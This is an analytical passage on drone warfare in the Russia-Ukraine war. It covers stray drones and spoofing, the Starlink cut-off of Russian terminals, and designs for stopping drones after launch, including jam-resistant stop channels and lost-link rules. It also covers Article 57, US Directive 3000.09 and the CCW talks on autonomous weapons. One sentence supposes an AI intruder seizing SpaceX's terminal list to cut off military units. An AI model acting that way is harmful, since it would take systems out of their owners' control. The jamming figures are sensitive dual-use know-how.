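None of these sources shows that a stray drone had a working link through which Ukraine could have stopped it. The closest evidence is in Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). Hanno Pevkur, Estonia's defence minister in May, said there that "kill switches" could destroy a drone "remotely and automatically" if someone saw it leaving its course. He was describing measures he had discussed with his Ukrainian counterpart, and he didn't say that the drones already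 had them.

Remote and automatic destruction would also fail in different ways. An automatic system that relied on the satellite receiver wouldn't work against spoofing, because it would calculate that the drone was still on course. Remote destruction needs a link and an operator who knows where the drone really is. If the operator's map shows the position reported by a spoofed drone, it will be wrong too. Estonian radar could supply the true position, but on 19 May the Estonians and Ukrainians would have had about 14 minutes to identify the drone, contact each other and send the command before the F-16 fired.

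The Latvian defence ministry said the Krāslava drone "self-detonated". A command, a timer or a fault might have triggered this, but Army Technology doesn't say which.

Ukraine had strong reasons to use a stop command if it had one, because it was apologising to some of its closest allies and a friendly government was falling. The continuing incursions suggest that it usually couldn't stop these drones, or didn't know in time that they had strayed. NATO could still shoot them down, but Herem's account of the 39 includes only one shoot-down, on 19 May.

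Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, feared that Russia could "take control" of Ukrainian drones and send them towards civilians. Spoofing the position of a drone with no operator link would only divert it, and Russia might not know exactly where it would land.

### How Russia lost Starlink

Russia's trouble with Starlink began with piloted drones. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, and it has never been officially sold in Russia. Russian troops used smuggled terminals that front people in other countries had activated. From late 2025 they increasingly mounted terminals on attack drones, which let a pilot far behind the front watch the video and steer. The terminal communicates with satellites overhead, so hills and the curve of the Earth don't block the link, and a jammer on the ground has a harder time breaking it. The trade site DroneXL reports ranges approaching 500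 km, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Starlink in strike drones that reached Kyiv* describes one type, the BM-35, as largely immune to electronic warfare.

On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports six deaths, including one soldier. DroneXL reports that Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had contacted SpaceX the day before the attack, although the attack is often described as the trigger for the cut-off.

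By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine lost service if they moved faster than 90 km/h. This cut off fast drones but not terminals in Russian trenches. On 2 February, Fedorov announced a list of approved terminals and said SpaceX would disconnect all others. Russian channels began reporting mass failures on the evening of 4 February, and Fedorov confirmed on 5 February that Russian terminals no longer worked. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units that hadn't registered in time also had problems.

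### What the cut-off did

Beskrestnov, then advising Fedorov, said that "all command of the troops has collapsed" and that assaults had stopped in many areas. Reuters couldn't immediately determine the scale of the deactivation (Pruchnicka, 2026, *Starlink used by Russian forces deactivated on battlefield, Ukraine says*). Russia's deputy defence minister said the deactivation hadn't affected drone operations. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than a collapse, because Russian troops still had ordinary radios and cables.

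Posts by Russian war bloggers are better evidence that the disruption was serious than statements from either government, because the bloggers were embarrassing their own side. One wrote that control over parts of the front had "rolled back to 2022".

The cut-off resembled a natural experiment because an outside decision suddenly deprived one army of a communications network. But the most quoted figures, from Ukraine's General Staff, are poor evidence of a collapse. The General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. This fall of more than 40 percent began two to three days before SpaceX enforced the list. The speed limit was already in force, though it affected fast-moving terminals rather than command posts. The average for January and February was about 180 engagements a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following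 week looks fairly normal.

The cause of Ukraine's advance that month is also unclear. The Insider reports a calculation from Institute for the Study of War data that Ukrainian forces retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, but a more conservative estimate is 49. NATO officials directly linked the advance to the Starlink cut-off. But Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, and on 10 February Russia's internet censor slowed Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video. Anything measured after that date may partly reflect the Telegram slowdown.

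A better test would compare parts of the front where Russian units depended heavily on Starlink with parts where they had other links:

$$\text{effect} = \text{change where Starlink mattered} - \text{change elsewhere}$$

If daily assaults fell from 20 to 12 in the first group and from 20 to 17 in the second (invented figures), the cut-off would account for a fall of five rather than eight. Ukrainian units that lost Starlink because they registered late would provide another comparison, since they kept Telegram. None of these accounts makes either comparison.

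The evidence is better for drones, because the speed limit was designed to cut them off. The Insider found that Russia's Rubicon unit, which had regularly posted videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines since late 2025, posted none after the start of February. A drone can't send back footage without a video link, so the missing videos show that live control had stopped, but not necessarily that the strikes had. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed, however, that the Molniya drones that had been hitting supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in B2B News' *Russian forces lose Starlink access* (2026) thought that Russia had lost half its offensive capacity, and expected it to adapt.

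### False registrations and other links

Ukrainian hackers exploited Russian soldiers' attempts to get their terminals onto the approved list. According to The Insider, a group called the 256 Cyber Assault Division set up fake registration services on Telegram, and soldiers sent it the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and almost $6,000 in fees. The group also identified 31 Ukrainians who were willing to register terminals for Russia in their own names. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation.

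Some registrations apparently worked. A Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful ones, and Ukraine's agency for prisoners of war said that people in Russia were blackmailing prisoners' families into registering terminals. Even if the 200 are real, they are few compared with the thousands of terminals that Ukrainian officials said Russia had been using.

Russian units also turned to buried or surface cables, field telephones, radio bridges that pass internet data from one antenna to the next, and Russia's Yamal satellites. These satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, compared with roughly 550 km for Starlink. Sending a drone's video to its pilot and a command back through Yamal takes at least 0.48 seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 13 m. The distance to Starlink's satellites and back adds less than a hundredth of a second to the same exchange. Yamal's dishes are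 also large, and a Ukrainian expert told The Insider that they often give away the location of command posts.

For long-range drones, Russia expanded its use of mesh radio, which it had begun fitting to Shahed-type drones in 2025. Some other substitutes also predated the cut-off. ISW describes Molniya drones that relayed signals for other drones in September 2025, and carrier drones that used Ukrainian SIM cards. The loss of Starlink therefore probably sped up a change that was already under way. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its command networks.

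### Diverting, switching off and commandeering

The Ukrainian strays show that outsiders can still interfere with a drone after its operator's link is removed. Russia could do so without sending these drones a command, because they relied on another signal that it could fake or drown out. In Starlink's case, SpaceX ran the network, so it could disconnect drones and soldiers along the whole front by changing which terminals it served.

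Switching off a network has a much wider effect than diverting drones. SpaceX's decision affected thousands of terminals within days, while 39 drones strayed into Estonia over eight months. But a drone that loses its link may keep flying, depending on how it is programmed to respond. If it is flying at 150 km/h towards stored coordinates 150 km away when the network goes down, neither its own side nor SpaceX can call it back during the remaining hour. An outsider who cuts the link can therefore increase the danger to people near the target if the operator was about to abort.

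No outsider took control of a fleet and directed it at chosen targets in either case. Russia may have pushed drones towards NATO countries, but even the strike on Rēzekne doesn't show that it could choose where each one landed. SpaceX carried commands between Russian pilots and their drones, but none of these accounts suggests that it sent any of its own.

Ukraine's military also depends on Starlink. Pruchnicka reports that it uses tens of thousands of connections, including to pilot some drones. The Insider, citing sources who spoke to Reuters, reports that Musk ordered a shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region in autumn 2022. An intruder, human or AI, who gained control of SpaceX's list of approved terminals could disconnect Ukrainian units much as SpaceX disconnected Russian ones. To take over their drones, the intruder would also have to break into the pilots'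 ground stations or get past any authentication on the drones.

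## Designs and rules: stopping a drone after launch

Most of the drones that strayed into NATO countries seem to have flown until they crashed. Designers can make a launched drone easier to stop, or at least limit how long and how far it can fly after something goes wrong, but several of the obvious methods fail under jamming or let a jammer defeat the attack.

### Consent and veto

An operator can control the final stage of an attack in two ways. A drone with a consent design attacks only after the operator approves the target, while one with a veto design attacks unless the operator calls it off.

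Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an American drone that seems to need an operator's consent to attack. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. By that description, the drone should not attack if the operator can't respond.

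The best-known veto is the "wave-off" on the American Switchblade, a small loitering munition (a drone that circles while its operator looks for a target). Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, advertises it as a way to break off an attack shortly before impact. The Israeli Harop, another loitering munition, also lets its operator abort a dive. Both features need a working data link, so an operator cannot call off a drone that continues its attack after losing contact. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data connection.

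Suppose 1,000 drones each find a target, 20 of them the wrong one, and the operators always judge correctly when they have a link.

| Chance that the link works at the decisive moment | Consent design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 931 correct attacks, no wrong ones | 980 correct attacks, 1 wrong one |
| 30% | 294 correct attacks, no wrong ones | 980 correct attacks, 14 wrong ones |

In both rows, the army gives up 49 correct attacks for each wrong one it prevents. It loses 5 percent of its correct attacks with a good link, which a careful commander might accept, but 70 percent with a bad one. At that rate, an army short of drones will probably choose the veto design or drop the link. With a fibre-optic cable, requiring consent again loses few correct attacks, because jamming can't interrupt the request or the reply.

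### When the link fails

When a drone loses its control link, the safest response for people on the ground is usually for it to return or land. This also helps the defender, because anyone with a jammer beside a building could turn back every drone that approached, and the same drone could return the next day and fail in the same way. Designers of attack drones therefore have a strong reason to program them to continue after losing the link, even though they would then be flying without an operator's control.

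One compromise is to make a drone's response to a lost link depend on whether the operator has already chosen a target. If not, the drone turns back or lands. If so, it carries on to that target and no other. Jamming then can't protect a target the operator has already chosen, and it can't make the drone search for a new one.

The Ukrainian guidance modules come fairly close to this, since the pilot has to lock on before the software attacks. They depart from it in cruise mode, which keeps the drone flying ahead in case it regains the signal. At the opposite extreme, according to the Ukrainian radio specialist Beskrestnov, some Shaheds search for a target until they run out of fuel.

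A grace period of one minute before turning back would get a drone past small jammers. The portable Russian ones that CSIS described cover a circle up to 600 m across, which a drone flying at 25 m/s crosses in at most 24 seconds. The drone would also reach a target with one of these jammers beside it, because it would lose the link for at most the last 300 m, or 12 seconds. A jammer would have to cut the link more than 1.5 km from the target to make the drone turn back.

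### A stop command that is harder to jam

A stop command contains very little information, and engineers can exploit this. They spread a slow message over a wide band using a code that the receiver knows, as navigation satellites do. The receiver uses the code to gather the message back together, while the noise stays spread out. The improvement is roughly

$$G = \frac{\text{bandwidth}}{\text{data rate}}$$

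An operator could send a stop message of 100 bits, most of them a code proving that it is genuine, over ten seconds, or at 10 bits per second. Over a band of 1 megahertz, that rate gives a gain of 100,000. In the earlier example, noise from a jammer 500 m away reached the drone 4,000 times stronger than the operator's signal. With this gain, the stop message would end up 25 times stronger than the noise. Ordinary commands at 10,000 bits per second would have a gain of only 100 over the same band, so the noise would still be 40 times stronger than the commands.

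If the receiver needs a message ten times stronger than the noise, the stop message gets through until the drone is about 320 m from the jammer. The message takes ten seconds to send, during which the drone flies 250 m, so the operator has to start sending when the drone is about 570 m from the jammer, or 23 seconds before impact. By then the pilot may have lost the video, and somebody else, such as the crew of a second drone, would have to report any reason to stop.

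An outsider who stole the code could stop the drones but not steer them, as with Frankel's destruct code for nuclear missiles. That risk is more acceptable for cheap drones than for a nuclear deterrent.

### Timers, boundaries and self-destruction

An onboard timer needs no signal. When it runs out, the drone disarms, lands or blows itself up. Jamming can't stop the timer, and neither can spoofing, provided the drone doesn't set its clock by satellite.

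Timers are imprecise, though. A 600 km flight at 180 km/h takes 200 minutes. If planners allow 10 percent extra for headwinds, a drone that misses its target has up to 20 minutes left, enough for another 60 km. Such a timer would limit how far a lost drone could stray, but it wouldn't have kept one out of Estonia.

A geographic limit is more precise, because the drone stops when it leaves a permitted area. Like the automatic kill switch discussed for the Baltic strays, it fails against spoofing if the drone gets its position only from satellites. The limit would be much harder to spoof if the drone located itself with a camera and stored maps, or at least checked its satellite position against them.

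The designer also has to decide how a drone should stop its attack. A drone that explodes in the air leaves the enemy little to study, but over a town it still drops metal and burning fuel. Disarming the warhead is less dangerous to people below but leaves the enemy a nearly intact drone. Either mechanism will sometimes fail.

The mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, offers a legal precedent for dealing with such failures. It allows no more than 10 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup that makes them inert must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail at most once in 100 times. At these rates, up to 100 of 1,000 stray drones would still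 be armed with the first mechanism alone, and at most one with both.

| Way to stop or limit the drone | Under jamming | With a false satellite position | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort by ordinary radio | Usually fails near the target | Works if someone knows where the drone really is | Needs the link where it is weakest |
| Abort through a fibre-optic cable | Works | Works | Short range and a fragile cable |
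| Stop-only radio channel | Works closer to the jammer than ordinary commands do | Works if someone knows where the drone really is | Takes seconds to send |
| Return or land when the link fails | Works, and so defeats the attack | The drone may return to the wrong place | Gives the defender an easy way to stop every drone |
| Timer | Works | Works | Imprecise |
| Boundary | Works if the drone can navigate without satellites | Fails if the drone trusts only satellites | Depends on knowing the true position |

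### How long each drone is out of reach

A small attack drone that flies itself over the last 500 m is unreachable for 30 seconds at 60 km/h, the speed Molloy's interviewee gave, and for 20 seconds at 90 km/h.

At 60 km/h, the ten drones in Ukraine's reported 2024 trial would have taken three to five minutes to fly 3 to 5 km. Nobody has said how long they then searched, but a five-minute search would bring the total to up to ten minutes. Published estimates say the propeller-driven Geran cruises at about 180 km/h, so a 600 km flight takes about three hours and 20 minutes.

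To compare these intervals, suppose that at a given target, something happens once every ten hours on average that would make a commander call off the attack. A school bus might stop there, or the soldiers might leave. If such events come at random at a rate λ, the chance of at least one during an unreachable time T is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

The rate is invented and would be far higher at a busy crossroads. The table also shows how far a person walking at 5 km/h and a car driving at 50 km/h could go.

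| Drone | Unreachable time | Distance on foot | Distance by car | Chance of a reason to abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic, cable intact | None | – | – | – |
| Terminal guidance over the last 500 m | 20 seconds | 28 m | 280 m | 0.06% |
| Ukraine's 2024 trial | About 10 minutes | 830 m | 8 km | 1.7% |
| Molniya without antennas, 50 km at an assumed 100 km/h | 30 minutes | 2.5 km | 25 km | 5% |
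| Geran without a modem, 600 km | 3 hours 20 minutes | 17 km | 167 km | 28% |

The longer a drone flies, the more can change at its target before it strikes. In twenty seconds, a soldier can surrender or a child can run round a corner. In ten minutes, an ambulance can arrive and load the wounded. In three hours, a factory can change shifts, though a power station will not have moved. Governments could also agree a ceasefire while the drone is in the air.

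Just Security gives an example from the middle of this range. A brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It isn't clear whether the commander's approval still covers drones that go looking for the tanks one by one.

An enemy can also lengthen the time a drone is unreachable. In the earlier jamming example, a radio that didn't hop between frequencies lost its link about 7.7 km from the jammer. If a drone with that radio continues towards a target its operator has already approved, it is unreachable for five minutes instead of 20 seconds. An army that measures this interval on a test range without jamming will underestimate it.

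### The duty to call off an attack

The main rule on stopping an attack is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty to which both Russia and Ukraine are parties. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". The same applies if the target turns out to have special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

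Lawyers disagree about what this duty requires of someone who can't reach the weapon. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the duty doesn't bind an officer who has launched a drone with no link, just as it doesn't bind a gunner who has fired a shell. The officer must take precautions before launch, but the law requires nothing more afterward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) words the customary rule similarly, requiring each side to do "everything feasible" to call off such an attack.

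The opposing argument is that an army shouldn't escape a duty by building weapons that make the duty impossible to perform. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and all feasible precautions when choosing the means of attack. If two drones would do the job and the army can stop only one of them after launch, choosing between them is one of those precautions. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that rules on autonomous weapons ensure that humans supervise the weapons and can intervene and deactivate them in time.

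The British reading is hard to fault for a shell, or for a drone in its last 20 seconds. It looks much weaker for a three-hour flight, because whether a link is feasible depends on the whole flight, not just the jammed part. Russian crews have been redirecting Gerans through mesh modems, so Russia can't easily argue that reaching such a drone is impossible, at least within range of a relay. The risk that jamming would break the link near the target would not be a good enough reason for an army to leave the modem out.

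The words "becomes apparent" are also hard to apply to a drone with no link. Nobody can watch its camera, so nothing it records can become apparent to its owners during the flight. Read narrowly, the rule would let an army avoid the duty to suspend an attack by not watching. But commanders also learn things from radar, other drones and telephone calls. If they discover that a target list is wrong, they can still suspend the attack for drones that have not yet launched.

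None of this would have made the Zaporizhzhia strike lawful. If its planners sent the drone to a civilian petrol station, as Ukraine says, they broke the law when they chose the target, before the drone was launched.

### What American policy requires

The United States isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, but it has the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The first edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform and its communications failed or degraded, as they can under jamming, it must not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen.

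This turns the compromise described above into policy. A drone that had lost its link could finish attacking a tank already chosen but couldn't search for another.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current edition, drops the 2012 instruction to design semi-autonomous drones so that they don't start choosing targets when their link fails. The practical change is probably smaller than the omission suggests. Even under the 2012 rule, three senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside it. Under the 2023 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if its makers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode, so officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in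 cases of urgent military need.

The 2023 edition also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The 2012 edition had the time limit but not the area limit. A drone with no link can't ask for instructions, so it has to end the attack by itself, which in practice means it needs something like a timer or a boundary. However, the limits can be as generous as a three-hour flight across 600 km, if that is what the commander intends.

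The directive has a separate category for autonomous weapons whose operators can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators must be able to do this even when the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. Read literally, that excludes a drone whose operator supervises it over a link the enemy can jam. The category matters because its weapons are exempt from the senior review when they defend bases or vehicles against objects such as incoming drones.

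The 2012 edition also called for designs that minimised failures leading to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The current edition refers to unauthorised parties interfering with the weapon and requires tamper protection and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences. Before fielding, officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, although this doesn't help with drones already in flight.

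Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the 2023 edition of the directive at the Pentagon, has pointed out that American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. It also interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The two views are compatible, since the policy doesn't ban such weapons and none is publicly known to have passed the review.

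That may change. On 8 June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president was telling the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Just Security describes a White House memorandum, apparently the same order, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The deadline, counted from Weaver's report, fell in early September. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

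### Ukraine's ban

Ukraine reportedly forbids AI from making the final decision to strike. Coverage of its 2024 trial differed on whether the rule applies to strikes on any target or only to strikes on people.

Both versions of the rule require a human to choose the target, but neither requires that anyone be able to stop the drone afterwards. If a pilot locks on to a truck and then loses the link, the attack still complies because a human made the decision. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has chosen, the drone must not choose for itself. The sentence that the Pentagon dropped contained essentially the same requirement.

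The rule will be hard to enforce at the front. Some guidance modules already combine manual tracking with modes that recognise targets, so the only difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may be a software setting that an inspector cannot see from outside. Crews whose attacks keep failing under jamming have a strong reason to change that setting. Manufacturers are also working toward autonomous strikes. NORDA Dynamics expects to fly fully autonomous strike missions in early 2027, and either that plan or the rule will have to change if the ban covers every kind of target.

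### The definition agreed in Geneva

The international talks take place under the CCW, where decisions need consensus. A group of government experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

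Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, thinks the word "capable" makes the definition very broad, since it could cover a drone that can choose its own targets even when a pilot is flying it. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that description and says a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes. Analysts have argued since the report about whether the drone was acting autonomously. A test of capability would depend more on what the Kargu-2 can do than on how it operated in Libya.

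Sari also notes that the experts dropped the idea of "functional integration". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, still described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The adopted wording requires only that the weapons and components operate together. A reconnaissance drone that passes pictures to an attack drone might therefore count as part of the weapon. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

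Neither the American nor the UN definition depends on whether anyone can stop the weapon. A plain reading gives some odd results.

| Drone | Can its owner abort? | American category | UN definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone flown by hand | Yes, while the cable holds | Probably exempt, like wire-guided munitions | Not covered |
| Terminal guidance to a target the pilot chose | Not after the link fails | Semi-autonomous | Not covered, unless the software could also choose |
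| Geran flying to fixed coordinates, no modem | Never after launch | Semi-autonomous | Not covered |
| Self-targeting drone with a working link | Yes, while the link holds | Autonomous | Covered if its attack results in loss of life |
| Self-targeting drone with no link | Never after launch | Autonomous | Covered if its attack results in loss of life |

The UN definition excludes the Geran, which is unreachable for longer than any of the other drones, but includes a self-targeting drone that its operator could call off at any moment. This distinction can reasonably be defended, because a person chose the Geran's coordinates and can answer for them, whereas nobody chose the self-targeting drone's particular target. But a rule written for drones that choose their own targets will do little about drones like the Geran that can't be reached after launch.

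### What the experts kept and what they lost

According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft both defined these weapons and restricted their use. It prohibited using them where an attacker can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also required human judgement and control, with specific measures for putting them into practice, and adequate predictability and reliability.

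The ICRC wanted to restore a restriction from earlier drafts that would have limited autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. A tank would still be a military objective half an hour later, so the restriction would partly compensate for being unable to send an abort command during the flight. It would also have ruled out searching for propane tanks at a petrol station. It wouldn't protect a surrendering tank crew or a family sheltering beside the tank. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

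Delegations changed the draft again before adopting it. The following week, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (automatic transcript) that the final text still required control and human judgement and specified how people were to exercise them. He listed measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, but didn't mention an ability to stop one after launch. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

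Russia welcomed the report and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes. A state could meet that standard by choosing a target area and launching a Molniya, even if it had no contact with the drone after launch.

### The Review Conference

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Most states wanted to open negotiations on a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how that proposal was weakened. By about two in the morning, the draft on the screen was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and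 a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts will report back in 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, writes that the rules could be binding or optional. Like Russia, the United States had resisted, proposing five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules.

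Drone technology has changed quickly in this war. Russia went from its first documented fibre-optic drones to the reported self-targeting strike in Zaporizhzhia in about two years and four months.

Løvold concludes that states wanting strict rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW as well, after it failed to produce a ban. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and in 2025 Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations under the mine ban because of the war.
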